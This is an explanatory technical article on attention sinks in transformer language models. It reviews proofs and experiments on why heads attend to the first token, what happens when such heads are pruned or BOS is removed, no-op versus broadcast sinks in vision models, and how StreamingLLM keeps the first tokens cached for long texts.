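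A first-layer head in Gemma 7B, an open Google language model, shows the mechanism. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes the head as following an if–else rule. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to BOS. In the plotted example, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head changes the residual stream very little by default and a great deal when it attends to the apostrophe.

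### A task that requires a sink

The apostrophe head uses a sink as an off switch, though another mechanism might have worked equally well. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for one simplified task.

Each sequence in this task starts with BOS and contains exactly one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS. Everywhere else it must output zero. Three numbers in each token's vector are flags that mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary, and the rest are random content, which is zero for BOS. A sequence might begin like this, with two content numbers per token:

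| Position | Token | Flags (BOS, trigger, ordinary) | Content | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Ordinary token $z$ | 0, 0, 1 | 0.4, −0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | Trigger $t$ | 0, 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 |

Let $V$ be the matrix that turns a token's vector into its contribution to the output. BOS can attend only to itself, so the output at position 1 is $V$ times the BOS vector. This product has to be zero, so BOS contributes almost nothing wherever it receives attention.

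At position 2, the ordinary token divides its attention between BOS and itself. BOS contributes nothing, so the output is roughly $\alpha_{22}Vz$, where $\alpha_{22}$ is the attention weight from $z$ to itself. This output also has to be zero, so either $\alpha_{22}$ is close to zero, which makes BOS a sink, or $Vz$ is close to zero.

The trigger rules out a near-zero $Vz$. If $V$ erased $z$, the output at position 3 would be a multiple of $Vt$ whatever $z$ contained. But raising the first content number of $z$ from 0.4 to 1.0 changes the required output from (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3) to (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3), and these cannot both be multiples of $Vt$. A model with a small error therefore has to keep $Vz$ away from zero and give nearly all of the attention at position 2 to BOS.

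The argument extends to longer sequences because adding a token to a softmax can only lower the weights of existing tokens. Ordinary tokens after the trigger need a further step in the argument because they must not attend to the trigger as well.

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the theorem describes what happens as the error shrinks. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every one-layer model with a worst-case error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

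$$\Pr\left[\alpha_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \text{ at every non-trigger position } i\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

The theorem guarantees that such an $\eta$ exists but gives no value for it.

With ReLU attention, the sink is unnecessary. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and Ran-Milo divides the results by the number of non-BOS tokens so far, so the weights need not sum to one. An explicit choice of matrices solves the task with no error. An ordinary token's trigger flag is zero, so all of its scores are zero, it attends to nothing and it outputs zero. In the example, the trigger gives a weight of 1/2 to $z$, 1/2 to itself and 0 to BOS.

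Ran-Milo trained both kinds of model on sequences of 16 tokens. Across 1,000 test sequences, the one-layer softmax model put almost all of its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position. The ReLU model solved the task about as accurately while putting almost no attention on BOS at those positions.

### How far the theorem reaches

The guarantee is much weaker for deeper models. At least one layer must have a sink at one or more non-trigger positions, but the theorem does not specify which layer or position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer put almost no attention on BOS, while other heads had strong sinks. The result for deeper models also covers only stacked attention layers, without feed-forward blocks or the residual connections that let a real transformer carry a token forward unchanged. Ran-Milo included residual connections only in the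 experiments.

The theorem proves that plain softmax attention needs a sink for this task. No one has shown that all the sink heads in Llama or Gemma perform such a task, so some of their sinks may exist for other reasons.

Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, point out that the proof makes a strong assumption, namely that any two tokens that can occur together anywhere in a sequence can also occur at positions 2 and 3. Real text need not satisfy this, especially if the vectors encode position. Their own theorem drops this assumption but assumes that BOS has a value of zero. It covers a head that copies an earlier token's vector when active and outputs zero otherwise.

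Their geometric conditions are met, for example, when all the input vectors lie on one side of a plane through the origin and the value matrix preserves every direction they use. No weighted average of ordinary tokens' values can then be zero, so an inactive token must put all its attention on BOS. Súkeník and colleagues report that these conditions hold in the pretrained models they examined, but the theorem applies only to heads that switch off completely.

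Experiments on language models also point to the requirement that weights sum to one as a cause of attention sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax in their 60-million-parameter models with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. They trained one sigmoid model with its weights rescaled to sum to one and another without this constraint, rescaling the second model's weights only when measuring sinks.

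| Attention function | Weights sum to one | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |

Sigmoid attention has almost no sinks unless its weights are required to sum to one. In models with a billion parameters, unnormalised sigmoid attention reduced the sink rate from 45.1% to 2.5% but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

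### How training strengthens a sink

Ran-Milo's theorem describes models that already solve a task, not how training produces them. Su and colleagues list this gap as a limitation of the no-op theory, which leaves largely unexplained how attention scores and small values reinforce each other during training. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) had already studied this reinforcement in a model small enough to analyse.

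The Bigram-Backcopy task uses sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one follows fixed probabilities that depend only on the current character and are estimated from a collection of Shakespeare's text. Three characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. The character after a trigger copies the one before it, so "h" followed by "e" leads to another "h".

Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward block on this task. The head attends to the previous character at triggers and to BOS, which has the shortest value vector, at all other characters. When they switched off the head, the model could no longer copy but predicted the other characters as well as before. When they switched off the feed-forward block, the ordinary predictions became nearly random, while copying remained much better than chance. The head therefore does nothing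 useful after an ordinary character. Guo and colleagues call a head *active* on tokens where it contributes substantially to the residual stream and *dormant* where it contributes very little.

The model solved the task almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps, yet the attention score of BOS kept rising and its value kept shrinking long afterwards. Guo and colleagues explain this by mutual reinforcement:

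1. After an ordinary character, the feed-forward block already predicts the next one, so the values of earlier characters only disturb the prediction. Training shifts attention to BOS if its value does less harm.
2. As BOS receives more attention, whatever remains of its value disturbs the prediction more, so training removes the harmful part.
3. A less harmful value makes BOS an even better place for attention.

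The other characters' values can't shrink in the same way because the head needs them for copying.

To analyse the process mathematically, Guo and colleagues simplified the model and studied the two changes separately. When the BOS value is held small and constant, the BOS token's attention score grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$ with training time $t$, plus a bounded amount. Each additional unit of score multiplies the total training time required by about 7.4, so a sink can keep strengthening long after the model has learned the task. When the attention score is held very high, the value approaches a vector whose entries are all equal. In this simplified model, such a vector adds the same amount to the output score of every next character, which leaves the prediction unchanged. With 64 characters, the vector is about an eighth as long as a typical random starting value.

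The analysis does not show that a strong sink must form, because it also allows solutions without one, in which the BOS value cancels the average of the other values. This cancellation depends on how often each character has occurred. The simplified model holds those counts fixed, but they vary in real text, so one fixed BOS value could not cancel the others every time. Guo and colleagues report that trained models end up with high scores for BOS.

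OLMo-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, showed a similar pattern. In layer 24, attention to the first token and to full stops rose quickly and settled at more than 90% of the total. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the values of these tokens shrank while the first token's score rose roughly logarithmically. These results closely match the theory, but they come from one layer and one short prompt.

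### Active on code, dormant on prose

A head can also be dormant on an entire kind of text. Guo and colleagues identified head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, counting from zero, as an example. It attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia articles but spreads its attention over other tokens on code from GitHub.

When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, the model predicted code much worse, but its predictions on Wikipedia hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than the attention pattern alone, because it measures the head's effect on predictions. The sink on Wikipedia therefore marks a head that contributes little on that text but is useful for code. They also report that the behavior of many other heads changes with the text, but the conditions that activate those heads are harder to interpret.

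### The over-mixing hypothesis

Barbero and colleagues consider the network as a whole. Each attention layer mixes information from different tokens, and too much mixing can make the tokens' vectors so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart. In a simplified transformer without residual connections or non-linear functions, the differences between the vectors shrink exponentially with depth. A related problem is that long inputs can make the vectors of the last two tokens nearly identical when the tokens are the same.

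To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much the final vector of token $j$ changes after a small change to the starting vector of token $i$. They derived an upper limit for a network with $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{i \to k_1 \to \cdots \to k_{L-1} \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

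Here $x_i^{(0)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the start, and $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar\alpha_{j,k}$ is the attention from token $j$ to token $k$, added up over all heads in the layer, plus 1 if $j$ and $k$ are the same token. This extra 1 represents the residual stream. (The theorem as printed divides it by the number of heads, but the proof leads to the form given here.)

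A change can travel from token $i$ to token $j$ by many routes, moving to a later token or staying where it is at each layer. The strength of a route is the product of the weights along it, and the limit adds up the strengths of all the routes. A change to any token after BOS can never pass through BOS, because the causal mask prevents BOS from attending to later tokens. Attention to BOS therefore leaves less attention for these routes.

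Attention to BOS can greatly lower the limit. Suppose a network has $L$ layers with one head each, and a share $s$ of each later token's attention goes to BOS. The routes to a given token from all starting tokens except BOS then have a total strength of $(2-s)^L$. With 32 layers, the total is about 4.3 billion if $s$ is 0 and about 340 if $s$ is 0.8. These totals are upper limits, and the actual effect of a change may be far smaller in both cases. The derivation also ignores how changing a token alters the attention weights themselves.

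### Removing BOS from Gemma

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B with a paragraph about Shakespeare. They changed "greatest" to "best" in the phrase "the greatest writer in the English language", which kept the number of tokens the same, and measured how much each token's vector changed in each layer. They ran the test with and without BOS at the start. Without BOS, the change spread much further, and the four heads they plotted distributed their attention more evenly.

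They also asked Gemma to add lists of numbers. The tokens' final vectors were more alike without BOS, and the difference grew as the lists got longer. Both results fit the hypothesis, but removing BOS may also disrupt the model in other ways. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always in first position, removing it reduced the sink rate from 90.8% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on BOS as much as these models do, the test compares a working model with a badly impaired one, and the greater spread may have causes other than the missing sink.

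The hypothesis also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts. To test this, Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on much longer texts had many. The models had similar losses, so the difference does not simply reflect better or worse training. The no-op argument could also explain this result, because a longer text contains more tokens that are irrelevant to any particular head.

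### Do larger models have more sinks?

More layers give more opportunities for mixing, so the hypothesis predicts stronger sinks in larger models. Barbero and colleagues measured the Llama 3.1 family with a stricter threshold than usual, counting a head as a sink only if it gave the first token more than 0.8 of its attention on average. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads above 0.8 | Heads at or below 0.8 |
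|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% | about 3,500 |

The result for the largest model, often rounded to 80%, is a share of heads, although the paper's introduction also describes it as the share of attention that BOS receives.

These results don't contradict those of Gu and colleagues, who compared five model families and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia. Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3, at which Llama-3-8B already has a sink rate of 99.0%, so larger Llama 3 models could hardly score higher. At Barbero and colleagues' threshold of 0.8, the similar Llama 3.1 8B scores only 46.0%, which leaves room for an increase. Both teams used 64-token texts, and Barbero and colleagues took their prompts from Gu and colleagues' dataset, so the threshold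 is the main difference, and it makes the two sets of percentages not comparable. Nearly all heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have a sink at 0.3, but the sinks can still get stronger with size.

The ceiling does not explain every case. In Llama 2, the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3 was 92.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 91.7% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so it did not rise with size even though it was below the ceiling. However, these two models differ much less in size than the Llama 3.1 models, which span a fiftyfold range.

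The Llama 3.1 trend is also weak evidence for over-mixing in particular. It rests on only three models, which differ in depth, width and number of heads. Although the share of heads with a strong sink rises, the number of heads without one grows more than sixfold. The no-op argument could also explain the rising share, because if a larger model has more specialised heads, a larger share of them may not be needed on any given text.

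### Do the two explanations compete?

The no-op and over-mixing explanations are mostly compatible. The no-op argument concerns what one head adds to one token, while the over-mixing hypothesis concerns the combined effect of many heads over many layers. A head that puts nearly all its attention on a token with a near-zero value vector adds almost nothing and passes on almost no information from other tokens, so the same sink can serve both purposes.

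A token can avoid mixing in information from other tokens by attending either to a sink or to itself, a pattern known as diagonal attention. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B put at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal. Preventing over-mixing therefore doesn't by itself explain why sinks are so much more common than diagonal attention.

One reason may be that sinks need smaller query and key weights than diagonal attention, and weight decay penalises large weights. In a simple case where all $T$ tokens, including BOS, have perpendicular vectors, the penalised measure of weight size is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ for a sink and to $T$ for diagonal attention. For 1,024 tokens, it is 32 times as large for diagonal attention. Súkeník and colleagues proved similar advantages under more general conditions, but not for every task. Diagonal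 attention also adds the token's own value to the residual stream, which is a disadvantage when the head should add nothing.

The over-mixing explanation does not strictly require the sink's value to be near zero either, since a sink with a long but constant value would also keep attention away from other tokens. Yet when Gu and colleagues gave heads an extra key with a fixed value, most heads stopped attending to it once that value became long. This favours the no-op argument. So do the sinks in the one-layer models that Guo and Ran-Milo each trained, because a single layer cannot mix tokens repeatedly across layers.

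Súkeník and colleagues also tested the claim that mixing makes tokens more alike. They proved that spreading attention more evenly doesn't necessarily do this, because the value and output matrices can counteract it, but they found that these matrices rarely did so in the trained models they examined. When they replaced the attention weights in Llama-3-8B with uniform ones, the tokens' vectors became considerably more similar. Limiting mixing is therefore a benefit of sinks in trained models, but the need to switch off individual heads better explains why the sink has a near-zero value.

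## Can heads that mostly attend to the first token be removed?

If a head attends to the first token because it has nothing to add, removing the head should make little difference. Guo and colleagues switched off one such head in Llama-2-7B and found that it made little difference for Wikipedia articles but a larger one for code. Later studies removed many heads at once and measured what the models could still do.

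### Switching heads off for one input

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared 12 criteria for calling a head inactive, based on six measurements:

- the average attention weight on the first token
- how strongly attention concentrates on a few tokens, wherever they are
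- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all the value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens

Each measurement gives two criteria, one using the raw number and one dividing it by the average for all heads in the same layer. For the average output length, the second version is

$$s_h = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\lVert o_i^{(h)}\rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\lVert o_i^{(h')}\rVert}$$

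where $o_i^{(h)}$ is the output of head $h$ at token $i$, $T$ is the number of tokens and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. A head counts as inactive if $s_h$ is below a threshold.

The team took its inputs from MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For each input, they scored all the heads, set the outputs of the inactive ones to zero and let the model answer. The table gives the largest share of heads they could switch off while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's.

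| Model | Chosen by first-token attention | Chosen by the best other criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The last column has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the best of 11 criteria for each model, chosen after the results are known. But the relative output length $s_h$ alone identified more removable heads than any other criterion in 8 of the 14 models, and it ranked in the top three in 13. Output length is therefore a better guide than attention to the first token for choosing which heads to remove.

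This is partly because sinks are not always on the first token. OLMo-2 models tend to use a second sink later in the text, and Qwen2.5-7B often uses the second token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold for first-token attention to 0.077 before 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct counted as inactive on MMLU, so some of the heads they switched off may have placed over 90% of their attention elsewhere. The concentration measure would detect a sink at any position, but it also flags heads that concentrate their attention on a useful token, and it was not the best criterion for any model.

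"Inactive" is a relative term here. Marking 15% of the same model's heads as inactive with $s_h$ required a threshold of 0.457, so a head whose output was almost half its layer's average could still count.

The team selected heads separately for each input, so the 12% figure also does not mean that an engineer could delete 12% of the heads. Suppose a model has 100 heads and each is idle on a random 12% of inputs. About 12 heads could be switched off on any one input, but none could be deleted permanently. The Llama-2 head that matters only for code is a real example of a head that is idle on some inputs and needed on others.

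The method also does not save computation, because the best criterion requires the head's output, which the model must compute before it can discard it. The tests covered only tasks in which the model chooses an answer in a single pass. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that when a model generates longer text, switching off one head by mistake could spoil all the text that follows.

### Deleting heads for good

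Permanently deleting heads is a harder test, because the same heads are missing on every input. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by average attention to BOS on MMLU questions. They first removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with high BOS attention hardly changed MMLU accuracy, but removing one with low BOS attention had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

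They then removed the highest-scoring heads together, sparing those in the first and last layers, and did not retrain the models. For comparison, they adapted two existing pruning criteria. Mag-SP removes the parts with the smallest weights, and Wanda-SP also considers the size of the inputs to those weights. None of the three methods included a correction after pruning, so the results compare ways of choosing what to remove and don't represent the best pruning available.

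The table shows results at a pruning level of 12.5%. The multiple-choice figure is an average over eight question sets. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves by writing out the steps.

| Model | Version | Multiple choice | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Intact | 64.8% | 39.2% | 10.2 |
| | BOS heads removed | 64.1% | 26.3% | 11.3 |
| | Wanda-SP | 59.4% | 2.4% | 13.5 |
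| Llama-3.1-8B | Intact | 67.3% | 49.1% | 7.7 |
| | BOS heads removed | 66.9% | 44.5% | 11.2 |
| | Wanda-SP | 64.7% | 15.0% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Intact | 64.9% | 86.1% | 17.3 |
| | BOS heads removed | 64.3% | 31.7% | 19.9 |
| | Wanda-SP | 61.8% | 18.8% | 18.5 |

On multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all three models. Mag-SP did much worse, with averages between 50% and 54%. At 25% pruning, the models without their top BOS heads still averaged 60% to 63%, and the larger Gemma-3-12B fell only from 71.6% to 69.4%.

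The mathematics results are less encouraging. Qwen3-4B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K at a level of removal that lowered its multiple-choice score by 0.6 points. This fits the warning about generated text, since a damaged model has many chances to make a mistake in a written solution. The loss varied widely between models, and Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its original score. Perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B rose by nearly half with 12.5% of heads removed, and reached 20.6 with 25% removed. Many BOS heads can therefore be removed with little effect on multiple-choice accuracy, but removing them can still harm performance on other tasks.

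Zeroing heads did not make the models measurably faster either. Sok and colleagues reported speedups only for removing whole layers, which they chose by average attention to BOS. Removing 25% this way cut running time by 20% to 25% but raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity above 2,000.

### Why removing BOS does more damage

A model can lose many heads that attend to BOS and still work, yet fail when BOS itself is missing. The two changes have opposite effects on a head's output. Suppose a head gives BOS a weight of $a$ at some token, the value of BOS is zero, and $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the other values. Then

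$$o_{\text{with BOS}} = (1-a)\,\bar v, \qquad o_{\text{without BOS}} = \bar v$$

because the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. With $a = 0.95$, deleting the head removes an output of only $0.05\,\bar v$. Deleting BOS makes that output 20 times larger, so a head that was nearly silent now adds an average of ordinary values to the residual stream.

Removing BOS affects every head that used it, including heads that are useful on some tokens and attend to BOS on the rest so that they add little to the output. This fits the sharp rise in loss that Barbero and colleagues saw when they removed BOS from their small models. Pruning some heads, by contrast, leaves BOS in place for the others.

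Damaging a sink token can be just as harmful. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) disabled the sink's unusually large channels in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text together. Disabling them only at the sink token cut accuracy on a test of audio and video understanding from 71.6% to zero, which suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers. Disabling the same channels at a random token that also counts as a sink under a looser definition left accuracy at 69.9%.

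### Similar attention, opposite effects

The same study provides evidence against using attention to choose which heads to remove. Yoo and colleagues removed heads from Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time and tested whether sound misled the model about the video, or video about the sound. Head 3 in layer 15 gave the sink 0.76 of its attention on average, and removing it raised accuracy by 0.9 points on questions about the video and 0.5 on questions about the sound. Head 10 in layer 24 gave the sink a similar share, 0.78, but removing it lowered accuracy by 3.4 and 0.5 points. A head that gave the sink 0.88 also proved useful.

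These heads are selected examples, so they show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. They are also compatible with the no-op argument, because each head's score is an average over tokens. A head with a score of 0.78 might give the sink 78% of its attention at every token, or all of its attention at 78% of tokens and none at the others, where its output could be essential.

Yoo and colleagues favour another explanation, that the sink's value vector, though short, adds a shared bias that the model uses. To test this, they rotated the heads' outputs towards the sink's value vector without changing their length. In the 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on one benchmark rose from 40.2% to 40.9%. Rotating towards the value vector of a random video, audio or text token lowered accuracy to about 37%. The direction of the sink's value vector seems to matter, but the gain is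 small and the team tuned the strength of the rotation for each model. The experiment also doesn't establish that this bias explains why particular heads were useful.

### No-op sinks and broadcast sinks

Fesser and colleagues distinguish *no-op sinks*, which let a head add almost nothing, from *broadcast sinks*, which have longer value vectors and send the same vector to many tokens. Both produce the same bright column in a plot of attention weights. Their bound on the length of a sink's value vector applies only when the head's output is close to zero, so it does not rule out broadcast sinks.

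Two measurements separate the types. The first is the length of the sink's value vector compared with those of other tokens. The second is the rank of the head's output, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its outputs at different tokens vary. If nearly all attention goes to one token $s$ with a substantial value, the matrix $O$ of outputs is approximately

$$O \approx A_s v_s^{\top}$$

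where $A_s$ lists the attention that each token gives to $s$. Every row is then a multiple of $v_s$, so the rank is close to one.

Fesser and colleagues built a toy task for each type, using sequences of 32 random vectors. In the no-op task, a single head had to leave some tokens unchanged and cancel out the others. The head gave a dedicated sink token 99.3% of its attention when it had to leave a token unchanged and 1.2% when it had to cancel one out. The vector the sink contributed was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary token's.

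In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to find the token that pointed furthest in a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it to every token. The position of this source token varied between sequences, and the second layer gave that token 96.7% of its attention. The table compares the errors after changes to the sink in the no-op model and in the second layer of the broadcast model.

| Change | Error, no-op task | Error, broadcast task |
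|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
| Use the sink's value from another sequence | 0.019 | 1.95 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another sequence | 0.500 | 2.01 |
| Remove attention to the sink | 0.144 | 2.27 |

In the no-op task, removing the sink's value vector does no harm, but attention to the sink is essential. In the broadcast task, the value vector matters too. After the swap in the third row, the output closely matched the other sequence's target, with an error of 0.23, so the sink's value vector was carrying the content.

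### Evidence from vision models

Fesser and colleagues then looked for both types in pretrained vision transformers, which process image patches rather than text. In DINOv2-G, many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Another group, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and outputs with a rank near one.

Interventions confirmed the difference between no-op and broadcast sinks. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero hardly changed the final representations of the image patches, but giving it an ordinary value changed them considerably. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero was disruptive. Replacing it with the sink value from a different image did much less damage than inserting an ordinary value, so broadcast sinks mostly broadcast something close to a constant across images.

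In a language model, the causal mask also prevents the first token from collecting information about the rest of the text, whereas any patch in a vision transformer can attend to the whole image and pass on what it collects. If the first token is always BOS, its value in a given head is the same for every text, so it can pass on only a constant. A sink later in the text, such as a full stop, could in principle carry information about the words before it.

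Changes to the architecture can move sinks without removing them. Registers are extra learned tokens that some vision models add to the image patches and discard at the end. In a version of DINOv2-G with four registers, these tokens received nearly all the attention that had gone to other sinks. Most acted as no-op sinks and a smaller group as broadcast sinks.

Gated attention multiplies a head's output by learned factors between zero and one, which gives the head another way to switch off. When Fesser and colleagues trained vision models with and without it, gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to none but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. The fall in no-op sinks appears only under a lenient definition, because the ungated model had almost none under a strict one. The rise in broadcast sinks appears under both definitions, but it comes from comparing one gated model with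 one ungated model.

They also tried a separate route for shared information, which pools all tokens into one vector and returns it to each of them. They added a penalty to discourage attention from duplicating this. With gating, the change reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image and kept image-classification accuracy at 60.6%, against 60.2% for the unmodified model. Without gating, broadcast sinks fell further, to 0.04, but accuracy dropped to 54.9%.

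### What an attention map can show

An attention map shows where a head's weight goes, so it can identify candidates for removal with little computation. It does not show how long the value vectors are, so it cannot distinguish a head that adds nothing from one that adds the same vector everywhere. Averaging the map over a text also hides the few tokens at which a mostly idle head may be active. Measuring the head's output shows how much it adds, but even a small output may matter to later layers. The only way to test that is to remove the head, and the result holds only for the kind of task tested, as Qwen3-4B's collapse on written mathematics shows.

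## How does keeping the first tokens make streaming possible?

A chatbot that runs all day processes far more text than its model handled at once in training. Its KV cache grows with every token, and many models fail once a text exceeds their training length, which was 4,096 tokens for Llama-2. Window attention is meant to address both problems by keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, so that memory use and time per token stay constant. However, models often break down as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) traced this failure to attention sinks and found that also keeping the first four tokens prevents it, a method they named StreamingLLM.

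### Why a window of recent tokens fails

Suppose that a token can attend to 1,000 positions, that the sink has a score of 10 and that all the others have a score of 0. The sink's weight is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+999} \approx \frac{22{,}026}{23{,}025} \approx 0.96$$

Each of the other tokens gets about 0.004% of the attention. Deleting the sink shrinks the denominator from 23,025 to 999, so each remaining weight rises 23-fold, to about 0.1%. The effect is the same as leaving BOS out of a prompt, except that the change begins in the middle of a text.

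The damage depends on how strong the sink is. Xiao and colleagues measured this in Llama-2-7B on 4,096-token texts. Outside the two lowest layers, more than half of the last token's attention often went to the first token. In those cases, deleting the first token would more than double the other weights.

The table shows the result for Llama-2-13B on a book of about 65,000 tokens from PG19, a collection of long books.

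| What the model can attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All earlier tokens | 5,641 |
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| A recent window, recomputed for every new token | 5.43 |
| The first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and the latest 1,020 tokens | 5.60 |

The full cache fails because the book is much longer than the model's training texts, while the plain window fails because it drops the sink tokens.

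Recomputing the window works even though it also drops the start of the book. The model processes the recent tokens as a new text each time, so the oldest of them attends only to itself and becomes a sink. In a plain window, the oldest token attended to earlier ones before they were dropped, so it does not become a sink.

The last row suggests that the wording of the first tokens hardly matters, but line breaks are not an ideal substitute because Llama-2 models tend to form sinks on them anyway. Gu and colleagues' tests with random tokens are cleaner evidence for the same conclusion.

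### The method step by step

StreamingLLM needs no further training and changes only how the model manages its cache:

1. The model stores the keys and values of the first four tokens permanently.
2. It stores those of later tokens until the cache is full.
3. Each new token then replaces the oldest one, not counting the first four.
4. At every step, the model numbers the cached tokens consecutively and uses these numbers as their positions.

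Suppose the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, and the model is processing token 9. StreamingLLM gives the seven cached tokens and token 9 the positions 0 to 7. Token 9 is still three positions after token 6, as in the original text, but it is now four positions after token 3 instead of six. Distances between recent tokens stay correct, while the first four tokens always appear to come just before the window. With a cache of 1,024 tokens, the model never handles a distance much above 1,000, even after millions of tokens.

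A model with rotary position encoding normally caches each key after rotating it. In StreamingLLM, the renumbering lowers a recent token's position by one each time the window moves, so the stored angle would soon be wrong. The method therefore caches keys before rotation and rotates them at each step. MPT models use ALiBi instead, which subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. For these models, StreamingLLM calculates the penalty from positions in the cache.

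Memory use no longer depends on the length of the text. For Llama-3-8B, a cache of 1,024 tokens takes 134 MB, compared with 137 GB for a full cache of 1,048,576 tokens.

### How many first tokens does a model need?

Xiao and colleagues varied the number of first tokens they kept and measured perplexity on 400,000 tokens from PG19. The total cache size was 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

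| Model | No first tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

A plain window that drops the first tokens raises perplexity enormously for Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B, but only by about half for Falcon-7B. Keeping just the first token is enough to fix this for every model tested except Llama-2-7B, which needs the first four.

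Xiao and colleagues suggest that models need to keep several first tokens when their training texts did not all begin with the same token. Llama-2's training data included a start marker, but the developers added it before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token. This explanation does not fully account for the table, because Xiao and colleagues think the other three models also lacked a consistent first token, yet those models need to keep only one.

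### Four million tokens

For a longer test, the team joined 100 books into a text of more than 4 million tokens, almost 1,000 times Llama-2's training length. They ran StreamingLLM on ten models from the same four families, with 2.8 to 70 billion parameters. Perplexity stayed stable throughout, apart from fluctuations at the boundaries between books.

On a single Nvidia A6000 GPU, StreamingLLM generated each token up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the window, with about the same memory use. Recomputation was the only other method tested that kept perplexity low, but it is slow because it processes the whole window again for each new token. Its time per token grows with the square of the window's length, while StreamingLLM's grows linearly. The 22.2-fold speedup is therefore relative to this slow baseline, not to ordinary decoding with a full cache.

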